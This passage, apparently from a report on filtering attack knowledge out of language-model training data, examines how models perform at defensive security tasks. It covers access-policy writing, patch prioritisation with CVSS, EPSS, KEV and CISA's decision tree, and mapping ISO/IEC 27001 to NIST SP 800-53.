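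The arrows are harder to obtain, because somebody has to specify which permissions can lead to others, and the tool will miss every path that uses an arrow they leave out. AWS's "Permissions management" label is a useful start but doesn't cover everything. For example, AWS labels the permission to hand a role to a service "Write", the same label as uploading a file. AWS also notes that its logs don't track this permission, so the policies its tool drafts from the logs never include it. Somebody has to add it by hand, and may not realise what it can do in combination with other permissions. *TAC* (2023) sorts the ways of acquiring extra permissions into five categories and reports that all existing detectors have gaps in their coverage.

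A catalogue of these combinations is level 2 knowledge, though much of it consists of facts about how products work. A patient reader or an attack-free model could build part of it from the manuals by checking whether each permission can be used to change who may do what. Other combinations depend on interactions between two services that neither manual mentions. People probably learn about most of those from researchers' write-ups and accounts of incidents, which a broad filter would remove.

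This matters less for the furniture company because it can buy or download a scanner that contains the catalogue. A model behind either filter could run the scanner, read the result and propose a change to the policy. The people who maintain the scanner still need attack knowledge, and a model behind a broad filter would be a poor assistant for that specialist work. The company would also have to repeat the scan, because permissions change. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracked the permissions of programs and other non-human accounts in one large organisation's Microsoft Azure cloud and found persistent patterns of escalation that a one-time check misses.

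### What language models do with access rules

Recent experiments have tested models on writing access policies and working out what existing ones allow. The models almost always produce valid code, but it often doesn't do what it should.

In an early test, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 lists of 35 to 180 requests to allow or deny. It wrote 100 policies, all valid, which on average handled 83.82% of the listed requests correctly. They also had an engineer describe 47 existing policies in loose plain language. From these descriptions, GPT-4 usually wrote policies that allowed some requests the originals denied and denied some the originals allowed, and on inspection its policies were too broad. Descriptions in a stricter format, which specified the user, the action and the bucket, produced more precise policies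 in most cases.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested understanding more directly on 587 AWS policies. For each policy, a model had to predict the outcome of 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet they described the policies fluently, and Grok 3 rebuilt an exactly equivalent policy from its own description in 93.7% of cases. Claude also described policies well but did much worse at rebuilding them. The typical mistakes are small and make access too wide. For example, a model asked to give developers access to the folder "project-data" might give them access to everything whose name starts with "project-". Newer models probably do better, but a solver can already determine exactly whether a policy allows a request.

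Splitting the translation into stages helps a good deal. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked Claude to turn 372 plain-English access rules into Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single prompt, Claude got 15.3% of the rules right, mainly because it returned no code for 295 of them. A second system first extracted the subject, action, resource and conditions, then checked the names against the organisation's own list and sent any errors back to the model. It got 50.3% right. On the 77 rules that both systems attempted, the single prompt got 74.0% right and the staged system 90.9%. Code counted as correct if it passed automatic tests, but the staged system had repaired some of those tests, so its scores may be too high.

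With the single prompt, Claude dropped the ownership condition from three of the five rules that had one, so permission to see "their own records" became permission to see everyone's. Models also tend to replace a particular person, such as the nurse assigned to a patient, with everyone in the same role. They also leave out explicit prohibitions, which causes harm only if another rule grants the prohibited access.

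Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, went further in the same direction. Their model, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and an ordinary program converts the form into a policy. They judged the output faithful to the original for 95.7% of 714 sentences, marking it with help from a language model but without knowing which system had produced it. In 18 of the 31 failures, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about what contains what. Another seven had the wrong trigger for a duty, and four had lost a condition. The software that enforces the policy also added risk because it could not check conditions such as "after registration closes". Unless the researchers left conditional permissions out, 98 of 715 permissions would have applied at all times.

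Mostofa and colleagues studied a task closer to an administrator's real work, since most companies have no tidy list of access rules. They had models reconstruct the intended policy for each of 228 software projects from its code, comments and documentation. Other models wrote test requests from the same evidence. After repair, at least 99% of the policies were valid. In OpenFGA, where most decisions depended on one condition or none, the policies gave the expected decision on 98.2% to 99.6% of tests. Agreement was lower in Cedar (82.0% to 86.5%) and Rego (76.3% to 80.2%), where over a third of the tests involved six or more conditions. Two people reviewed 390 of the tests and found 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language, so faulty tests explain some of the disagreement.

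On 12 of the Cedar projects, the researchers also varied the evidence they gave the models. The policies agreed with the tests 91.9% of the time with all three sources, 63.8% with code alone and 57.9% with documentation alone. These large differences came entirely from information about the application and its users, which an organisation can give to any model. Like the hardening tests, these studies used only unfiltered models, but the errors they list concern who gets access, to which files and under what conditions. The studies also did not ask models to find chains of permissions that are dangerous together, a task where filtering is more likely to hurt performance.

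Because mistakes of meaning remain, checking a policy matters as much as writing it. Tests of a policy's structure caught only 9.2% of 120 permissions that researchers had deliberately made too broad. Habib and colleagues instead turn each finished rule back into an English sentence and ask a model whether the original text states it. This method, together with a few simple automatic checks, sent 10.5% of sentences to a person for review and caught 26 of the 31 real errors. *Say What You Mean* (2025) proposes a similar comparison of meanings for networks of household and industrial devices.

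Vatsa and colleagues, in their study of 587 policies, doubt that anyone can fully verify a policy drafted by a language model. If an administrator can give a complete and unambiguous specification, ordinary software can compile it without a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is no definite standard to check the draft against. Their tool therefore helps people read the resulting policy. It computes exactly which requests a policy allows, uses a model to simplify the description, and discards the simplification if it differs too much from the original. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%.

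Their dilemma applies to complete correctness, and a company can settle for less. The furniture company could not list every request it would ever want to allow, but it can easily state that nobody outside the company may read invoices and that only designers may delete anything. A solver can check any draft policy against those two rules, whether a person or a program wrote it.

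## Patch deployment: from a vendor's notice to an installed update

Careful settings and narrow permissions limit the damage a software flaw can do, but the flaw remains until someone installs the vendor's update. Patch deployment means installing those updates on the right machines soon enough, without breaking anything. The vendor has already written the fix, so the deployer's job is closer to logistics than to programming.

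In November 2026, Microsoft released an update that fixes CVE-2026-124194, a flaw in the email program Outlook that attackers were already using. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft's account of the attack. Someone sends a specially made message file and persuades the recipient to open it. Outlook may then contact a computer the attacker controls, without showing its usual warning, and give away information that lets the attacker pose as the user. Suppose a freight company has to install the update on 400 office computers.

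### Which machines need it

*Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, from CERT/CC, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the three sets of data a deployer starts with. The first is an inventory of the product versions in use, the second links each vulnerability to its fix, and the third links each fix to the versions it applies to. Suppliers usually provide the second and third, but only the deployer's company can make the inventory.

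Both the inventory and the matching are level 0. The difficulty is completeness, because nobody updates a computer that everybody has forgotten. Scanning tools do most of the matching, but they depend on good records. As of October 5, 2026, at least 1,983 CVE identifiers had appeared in public without a record in the central CVE list, according to Empirical Security, a firm that works on predicting attacks. A tool that reads only that list misses all of them, but a deployer who also reads the vendors' notices can catch them without knowing anything about attacks.

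### Why ranking became harder in 2026

Microsoft was fixing about 100 vulnerabilities a month in late 2025. In October 2026 it fixed a record 1,413 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. The researcher who discovered the Outlook flaw, for example, was using Anthropic's Claude.

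Vendors bundle many fixes together, so the work of installing updates has not grown tenfold. CERT/CC counts a bundle such as a service pack as one unit of work for the deployer, like a single patch. But a company runs software from dozens of vendors and can't restart every machine every day. It has to choose which updates to install first, and four public sources can help.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each vulnerability a severity from 0 to 10. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the score reflects how complex an attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how badly the attack would affect the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. It doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* contrasts a flaw scored 9.8 that nobody exploits with one scored 7.2 that criminals started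 using this morning. A team that patches in order of CVSS score would fix the 9.8 first, although the 7.2 is more urgent.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. The first version used 16 variables and was small enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes a much larger version that draws on malware activity, detections on users' machines, web discussion and internet scans. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version in June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities and scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.

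The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which lists flaws for which there is evidence of real attacks. In February 2026 it held just over 1,500 flaws. When the EPSS team released version 4, it was seeing attackers exploit about 12,000 different flaws every month. A flaw's absence from KEV is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to leave unpatched.

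Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to a priority. Deployers using CERT/CC's version consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much harm to people or to the organisation's mission could follow. For example, if attackers are exploiting a flaw on a server open to the internet but cannot automate the attack, the fix waits for scheduled maintenance when the possible harm is low. If the possible harm is very high, such as a catastrophic threat to safety, the organisation should act at once and stop normal operations if necessary.

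### CISA's version of the tree

In June 2026, CISA's binding directive *BOD 26-04* required US civilian agencies to use a simpler decision tree. The tree has four yes-or-no questions: whether an untrusted person can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether success gives the attacker total rather than partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers.

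| Machine and attack | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |
| Exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 3 days and investigation | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days and investigation | 60 days | 60 days |
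| Exposed and automatable | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 14 days | 3 days |

The Outlook flaw is in KEV. The freight company's office computers are not reachable from the internet, and the attack depends on a person opening a file, so it probably can't be automated. That puts the flaw in the top row, where the deadline is 14 days regardless of how much control the flaw gives an attacker. The new deadlines do not bind agencies until December 7, 2026, and CISA gave them until the end of November to fix this flaw.

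Using the table is level 0, but the table is easy to misquote. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide for customers, assigns three days and an investigation to every KEV flaw that gives total control. The table allows 14 days for such a flaw if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. A deployer who uses a language model should give it the table, because the model may have learned the rule from a faulty summary.

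### Ranking 600 findings

Suppose the freight company's scanner reports 600 different unpatched vulnerabilities. The counts below apply published rates to that number to illustrate the rules. The CVSS and EPSS rates come from Empirical Security's comparison across about 239,000 vulnerabilities. The KEV count uses the catalogue's share of all published vulnerabilities. The last row uses CISA's analysis of one large agency, which CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports.

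| Rule | Urgent, out of 600 | How well the rule chooses |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 304 | Attackers exploit about 18 of these somewhere in the next 30 days |
| EPSS, with the cut-off set to catch about as many | 36 | Attackers exploit about 17 of these |
| In KEV | 3 | Attackers have already exploited all of them |
| CISA's tree, three-day deadline | 6 | Another 234 have 14 or 60 days, and 360 wait for the next upgrade |

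Attackers would exploit about 24 of the 600 in the month. The CVSS and EPSS rules each identify roughly three-quarters of those, but following the CVSS rule takes eight times as much work. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the comparison. Given the size of the difference, there would probably still be one in a test less favourable to EPSS.

The KEV count is almost certainly too low for a real company, because companies run the widely used products that attackers prefer. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch in 2025. The count of six findings with a three-day deadline may also be too low. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects such deadlines to be frequent, CyberScoop reports. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

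The Outlook flaw's score of 6.5 is too low for the CVSS list, although criminals were using the flaw on the day the fix came out. Anthropic has recommended patching everything in KEV first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score. In the example, this rule marks at most 39 findings as urgent, including the Outlook flaw. The deployer can apply the rule at level 0 and needs only level 1 to explain to a manager why a flaw rated "medium" should be patched before one rated "critical".

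### Testing, rollout and rollback

The deployer first installs the update on a dozen computers and tests what people use Outlook for, including shared calendars and the add-in that files shipping documents. The deployer then releases it in stages, which administrators call rings, to perhaps 40 computers, then 150, then the rest. A fault that appears in an early ring affects fewer people. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) argues that the old monthly schedule no longer works at the current volume and recommends tightening the rings. The wait between rings depends on the deadline, which the ranking has already set.

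The deployer verifies the result by comparing the version installed on each computer with the one in the vendor's notice. Some laptops will have missed the update because they were switched off, and others will have downloaded it but not restarted. Testing, staged rollout and verification are all level 0.

The mechanics of rollback are also level 0, but rolling back restores the vulnerability, as does reinstalling a computer from an old copy. CERT/CC therefore recommends continuing to check machines after they have been fixed.

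The task is harder if the shipping add-in fails on 15 computers and the staff who use it cannot work. The company could roll those computers back and change a setting as a stopgap, such as blocking outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses. Whether that would stop the attack depends on what kind of connection Outlook makes and whether it passes through the company's firewall, which a laptop at home may not be behind. Judging this is a level 2 task, like choosing between two restrictions on a backup key. If the vendor has published a workaround, the deployer can follow it without knowing how the attack connects. Otherwise, a model behind a broad filter could suggest a stopgap but would have little basis for saying whether it works.

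An attacker who has already stolen sign-in information still has it after the update, so the company may also need to reset passwords and end open sessions. A deployer can infer this from Microsoft's description of the flaw. Finding out whether someone broke in is specialist work, and CISA requires it for the most serious combinations in its grid. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the sequence: preserve the contents of memory, collect the evidence and only then apply the patch, all within 24 hours of the KEV listing. Installing the update and restarting too early could destroy that evidence, so the deployer needs to wait until the investigators have it, but doesn't need to know how to analyse it.

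### How long organisations take

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, so it predates the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI. Even so, in 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew the entry point, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen passwords had been the most common entry point throughout the report's 19-year history.

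Organisations got slower at patching in 2025. They fully fixed 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities in their systems, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports on records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, which count instances, each being one vulnerability on one machine. The median instance took nine days to close, the same as before, but 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27%, and 9% stayed open more or less indefinitely. This median is probably so much shorter than the 43-day one because most machines get the update quickly and the last few take a long time. Times also vary by type of machine. Tenable puts the time to fix half the vulnerabilities at 36 days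 for Windows systems and 369 days for network appliances.

Attackers can be much faster. They had a head start on the Outlook flaw, and Tenable warns that exploitation can begin within hours of a vulnerability's disclosure. CISA (2026) expects AI to further shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation.

Ignorance of attacks does not seem to be why defenders patch slowly. Abbasi reports that organisations closed more instances in 2025 than ever before, but the number of KEV-linked instances grew from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. He blames manual sorting, approval steps and fixed maintenance windows. Qualys sells software to automate this work, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the diagnosis is consistent with the figures. runZero's *Beyond bugs* cites Verizon's estimate that organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week.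 If the problem is too little staff time, a model that matches notices to machines, schedules rollout rings and tracks down missing laptops would help, and it could do this work with either filter in place.

### Relying on other people's knowledge

The deployer can avoid thinking about attacks because other people have already done so. CISA calls a vulnerability "automatable" if attackers can reliably automate four steps: reconnaissance, preparing the weapon, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. Judging this requires level 2 knowledge, and in difficult cases an analyst may have to build the attack. EPSS likewise includes a classifier that recognises published exploit code. These sources show that a few specialists can study attacks while many deployers use their conclusions, but not that defence as a whole could do without attack knowledge.

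The division works well where the specialists have supplied all their answers. CISA says it publishes three of the four answers for every CVE, so the agency installing the patch has to assess only how exposed the machine is. Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, say that CISA's data feed still covers fewer than half of all CVEs. Both work for a company that sells prioritisation services. If they are right, a deployer will sometimes have to supply a missing answer. A model behind a narrow filter could make a reasonable estimate from the description. One behind a broad filter would do better to assume the worst and set the shorter deadline, which is safe but uses up the time that ranking was meant to save.

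The wording of a tree's questions also affects how much the deployer must know. CISA's exposure question is about reachability, so the deployer can answer it from a network diagram. CERT/CC's tree has a middle category, "controlled", for systems with protections that reliably interrupt an attack. The category also covers flaws that attackers can use only in combination with others, provided the chain is short. Judging either condition is level 2. CISA's question is less precise, but far more people and models can answer it.

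Outside data can also arrive late. KEV lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Some organisations patch earlier, using predictions and information about particular groups of attackers, but Abbasi found that such early patching accounted for just 12.1% of KEV-linked instances in 2025. EPSS helps because it predicts which flaws attackers will use, but it can't predict much about a flaw that has no record yet.

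### Reading a notice behind a broad filter

A broad filter would remove vulnerability descriptions from the training text, and notices consist largely of such descriptions. In the Outlook notice, for example, Microsoft classes the flaw as "spoofing", which ordinarily suggests a forged sender's address. A model that has never read such notices might conclude that the update concerns fake emails and that staff training could replace it. The full description prevents this mistake by mentioning the stolen sign-in information, but many notices contain little more than a label and a score.

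Other labels are more technical. According to Verizon, "use after free" and "heap-based buffer overflow" were among the five most common types of weakness in KEV. Both are programming mistakes in handling memory, and a model whose developer had kept secure programming material would be able to interpret these labels. A developer could also give the model this knowledge in a glossary supplied with each task. The glossary could be short, since the EPSS team uses only 22 broad categories of weakness.

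The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered biology data could answer questions about the removed material when given the relevant abstract, which suggests that a filtered model could handle most notices. But notices are written for trained readers and include less explanation than abstracts. Errors would be most likely in choosing a stopgap or supplying a missing SSVC answer. They would matter less for the Outlook update, because the KEV listing, the affected versions and the new version number are enough to get it installed.

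### Proving that the patch closes the hole

The freight company's tests showed that Outlook still works, but not that the attack has stopped working. To prove that a fix closes the hole, somebody has to try the attack before and after applying it. That is level 3 work, which belongs to the vendor and to specialists who validate exploits. *Vul4Py* (2026), a test of models that repair Python code, makes the same separation by pairing an exploit with ordinary functional tests for each vulnerability. The deployer runs only functional tests and trusts that the fix stops the attack.

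Most research on language models and patches concerns the programmer's work of writing and checking them. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists agents that write fixes separately from those that check whether a fix resolves the vulnerability without causing new problems. It also cites a benchmark in which leading agents were notably better at patching than at exploiting, a mildly encouraging result for anyone who wants a model that can patch but not exploit. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tests models on real vulnerabilities, giving them the location of the faulty code in one setting and making agents find it in another. These benchmarks test programming, so a good score would not show that a model can update a company's 400 computers without interrupting its shipping.

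The closest evidence on deployment comes from the hardening experiment by Hamara and colleagues, where package upgrades were among the mechanical fixes that agents handled well. The agents worked on one machine at a time. Deploying in rings, finding forgotten laptops and dealing with a broken add-in would be a harder test, but a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of attacks.

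## Compliance mapping and policy writing: turning standards into rules an organisation can follow

The settings, permissions and deadlines in the earlier cases often come from rules written outside the organisation, and many organisations must follow several sets of rules at once. Suppose a payroll company with 60 employees is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A new customer also wants it to meet SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls (technical or organisational protective measures) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two documents overlap a good deal, and the company wants to avoid repeating work.

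A mapping lists which requirements in one document correspond to which in another. For example, the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *NIST 800-53 Rev. 5 Crosswalk* (2022) matches the NIST catalogue to seven other schemes, including the federal rules on health records and a checklist for student records.

With a good mapping, the same evidence can meet requirements in several standards. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reuses evidence this way. In its example, the evidence for an invented energy company is an access policy, a report on multi-factor sign-in and a sample of the access log. One check of that evidence satisfied a requirement in each of ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the UK's Cyber Essentials.

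### Five relationships between two requirements

Many published mappings state only that two requirements are related. NIST's guidance on mapping, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), points out that anyone using such a mapping still has to read both documents to find out how the requirements are related. In NIST's method, the mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of item it compares, in which direction, and how complete it has to be.

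The mapper then chooses how to describe the relationships. One option, taken from set theory, is to treat each requirement as the set of things a company must do to meet it. If the company already meets requirement A and now has to meet requirement B, there are five possible relationships between the two.

| Relationship | Meaning | Work left to do for B |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Both demand the same things | None |
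| A is a subset of B | B demands everything in A and more | The rest of B |
| A is a superset of B | A demands everything in B and more | None |
| A intersects with B | They overlap, and each demands something the other does not | The part of B outside A |
| No relationship | They have nothing in common | All of B |

The mapper also records the basis of the comparison, which can be the wording, the meaning or the practical result. For example, two NIST frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The requirements only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

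Comparing wording or meaning takes careful reading but no knowledge of attacks, so it is level 0. Comparing results can be level 2. For example, if one standard requires encrypted files and another requires an isolated network, the mapper has to know which attacks each measure stops before calling them equivalent. Such cases are probably a minority, because standards tend to prescribe similar measures for similar problems.

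### Mapping the payroll company's requirements

An appendix to NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 4* (2013) maps the publication's controls to the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. The appendix, which *international information security standards* reproduces online, lists matching controls and marks with an asterisk any ISO control that only partly satisfies its NIST counterpart. Both documents now have newer editions, so the company would use NIST's current table for a real project, but the old appendix has useful examples that explain the mappings. The table below restates some of the appendix's entries in set terms.

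| ISO/IEC 27001:2013 | SP 800-53 | ISO relative to NIST | Work left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties (A.6.1.2) | Separation of duties (AC-5) | Roughly equal | Little or none |
| Review of user access rights (A.9.2.5) | Account management (AC-2) | Subset | Registering users and granting and removing access, which other ISO controls cover |
| Labelling of information (A.8.2.2) | Media marking (MP-3) | Superset | Little or none |
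| Security roles and responsibilities (A.6.1.1) | Security authorisation process (PM-10) | Intersects | Two of the three parts of PM-10 |
| No counterpart | Penetration testing (CA-8) | No relationship | All of it |

The ISO control on roles and responsibilities covers only part of PM-10, the control it is paired with. The ISO control requires the company to define and allocate all information security responsibilities, and one part of PM-10 requires the company to designate people for specific roles. PM-10's other two parts concern the process by which managers formally accept the risk of running a system. Assigning roles does not help meet those parts, but a company that has assigned every role might still mark PM-10 as complete. NIST uses this pair to explain why it added the asterisks.

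The labelling pair is easier to get wrong because the appendix gives it no asterisk in either direction. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage*, a community mapping of newer editions, notes that the ISO control covers information in every format, while the NIST control mainly covers media such as discs and paper. This difference doesn't harm the payroll company, because it starts from the broader ISO requirement. A company mapping from NIST to ISO could label all its backup drives, claim a match, and still fail the ISO requirement because its shared online folders have no labels.

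Eight of the 23 access controls in the old NIST catalogue have no ISO counterpart, so a certificate for one standard falls well short of showing compliance with the other. On the web page for the current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), NIST warns readers not to assume equivalence from its tables alone. A release in August 2025 added three items to the catalogue, and each addition means checking part of the mapping again.

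A model trained with either filter could do this work if it were given both documents. It might not have learned them in training, because a crude keyword filter might drop the whole of the old catalogue over control titles such as "Malicious Code Protection", "Honeypots" and "Detonation Chambers". The company can supply the NIST catalogue, which is free. ISO standards usually cost money (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *ReCon*), so a small company may be relying on what the model learned in training.

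### Scoring a mapping against an expert's

Suppose an expert finds 40 true matches between the two documents. A language model proposes 50 matches, and 30 of them are on the expert's list. The model's precision, the share of its proposals that are right, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the true matches that it found, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

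F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here that comes to 67%. The formula treats the two kinds of error alike, but their consequences differ. Each of the 20 false matches leads the company to believe it meets a requirement that it does not, so the gap stays open until an auditor or an intruder finds it. The 10 missed matches waste a few hours each, because the company repeats work it has already done.

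If an expert reviews every proposal, it is better for the model to propose too many matches than too few, because deleting a false match takes a few minutes, while finding a missed one means searching the whole catalogue. *CyBOKClaw* (2026), which maps teaching topics to a standard body of security knowledge, reports that exact-match scores greatly understated how useful the suggestions were to experts.

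Experts also disagree with each other. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their mappings with NIST's official references, and only four matched exactly. The other three pointed to different controls in the same family, which the researchers don't count as errors. A model that gave the same answers would have scored 57%. Simple keyword matching did much worse, with an F1 score of about 30% against the researchers' list.

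Even a careful reader can miss some false matches. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that mappings can go wrong without anyone noticing when two documents differ in legal force, in whom they govern or in what they mean by risk. For example, ISO/IEC 27001 and European data protection law both call for a risk assessment, but the standard is mainly about risk to the organisation, while the law is about risk to the people whose data the organisation holds. A leak of one employee's medical leave records might matter little to the payroll company but a great deal to the employee.

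### From a requirement to a usable rule

Once the company knows what it has to do, it needs a policy that turns each requirement into instructions for particular people. Take the requirement to review access rights. A hurried author might write:

> Access reviews should take place periodically.

Nobody could break this rule, because nobody has to do anything by any date. A usable version is longer:

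> In the first week of January, April, July and October, each department head checks every account that can open payroll data, including accounts that programs use. Within five working days of the check, the IT manager removes any access the department head has not confirmed. Only the finance director may approve an exception, in writing, with a reason and an end date no more than 90 days away.

The second clause has owners (the department heads and the IT manager), a scope (every account that can open payroll data), measurable conditions, and a process for exceptions. People tend to leave out the exception process. Without it, the first department with a good reason to break the rule will break it quietly, and others will follow.

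Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues offer a practical way to tell whether a condition is measurable. In their system, a condition consists of a piece of evidence, a comparison and a value. The result for a rule is "compliant" if all its conditions hold, "partial" if only some do, and "non-compliant" if none do. Missing evidence counts as a failure.

The access review might have three conditions: the number of reviews in the past year is at least 4, the share of accounts checked is 100%, and the longest delay in removing access is at most 5 working days. If one removal took eight days but the other two conditions were met, then k = 2 and n = 3, and the program reports "partial" with the removal delay as the gap. The vague clause can't produce any conditions because it contains no value to compare against. One weakness of this scheme is that it counts all conditions equally, so checking only half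 the accounts would get the same score as one late removal, although it is a much bigger gap.

Nearly all the drafting is level 0. Explaining the rule to department heads takes level 1, since they need to know that an intruder can use an account that a former colleague left behind. Level 2 knowledge of how quickly attackers find abandoned accounts would help the company choose the intervals, but the customer's contract may already set them. If it doesn't, the company can choose the shortest intervals its staff can manage.

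Approving an exception can require level 2 knowledge, because someone may have to judge a substitute measure, as with the restrictions on the backup key. The policy writer can leave that judgment to someone else by specifying who must be consulted, but the person consulted still needs the knowledge.

### How well models find gaps and draft fixes

Gap analysis compares a standard with an organisation's own policies, rather than with another standard as in mapping, and lists what the policies are missing. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tested models on 1,007 controls from the NIST catalogue and the real policies of two organisations, about 750 pages in all. Two security researchers first judged whether each organisation's documents covered each control fully, partly or not at all.

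Policies fully covered only 11% of controls in one organisation and 13% in the other. They partly covered more than 40% in each, typically addressing the subject but leaving out who was responsible, how often to act or which systems the policy applied to. Most of the two researchers' disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial. Before they settled their differences, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 and 0.71 out of 1.

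The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached F1 scores of 88.5% and 82.3%. That model is now old, and current ones probably do better. The procedure made a large difference:

| Procedure | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the control and the policies, and ask for a verdict | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| First retrieve relevant passages, then ask for the verdict, gaps and advice together | 64.9% | 65.4% |
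| Retrieve passages, decide the coverage, and only then look for gaps | 88.5% | 82.3% |

The model had the same general knowledge of security in every row. Only the text it read and the order in which it answered changed, which suggests that careful reading matters more here than remembered expertise. The strongest models' remaining errors were mostly confusions between "partial" and a neighbouring category. Saha and Shukla distinguish between errors in the same way as the mapping example. Calling partial coverage full creates false assurance, while calling full coverage partial creates extra work.

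Negi and colleagues ran eight small open models on an ordinary desktop processor and tested how well they could judge whether three real sets of policies met each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, the companion standard that gives guidance on the ISO controls. Certified auditors supplied the correct answers, and the best model, Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, matched them 80.7% of the time.

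That figure can mislead because one of the three sets met every control and another met most of them. A program that always answered "conforms" would have agreed with the auditors 60.6% of the time, and Mistral, one of the weaker models, agreed 65.6% of the time. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on conforming and non-conforming items, for which always giving the same answer scores 50%. On this measure, Granite scored 75.0% and Mistral 54.6%.

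The most instructive error was unrelated to security. The prompt contained both the ISO requirement and extracts from the policy, and many models treated the requirement as part of the policy. One reported that the policy covered data masking (hiding parts of sensitive records) when only the standard mentioned it, which is a dangerous kind of false match. The models' stated confidence didn't help catch the error. One model gave 90 or 95 whenever it answered "conforms" and 30 whenever it answered "does not conform", so its score added no useful information to the verdict.

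Researchers have studied policy drafting less than gap analysis. In Saha and Shukla's study, expert reviewers rated the identified gaps 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5 for correctness in the two organisations, but rated the suggested policy changes only 3.7 and 3.5 for usefulness. A model can detect that a clause has no owner, but it can't determine who in the company has the time and authority to do the job. Vaidya and colleagues tested the technical end of policy writing, where their models wrote invalid password settings. A parser or a trial run can catch mistakes of that kind, but no such check exists for a clause that reads well and assigns the work to the wrong person.

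These models were unfiltered too, but missing owners, unstated intervals and confusion between two documents have little to do with attack knowledge. A broad filter would do more harm if it also removed ordinary discussion of how to apply the standards.

### Rating threats

Attack knowledge is needed again when the organisation decides which risks matter. ISO/IEC 27001 requires it to assess the likelihood and consequences of each risk and to choose controls accordingly. The payroll company might rate stolen laptops and ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) from 1 to 5 on each. Rating the consequences is mostly level 0, since the company knows better than any attacker what happens if 9,000 people aren't paid.

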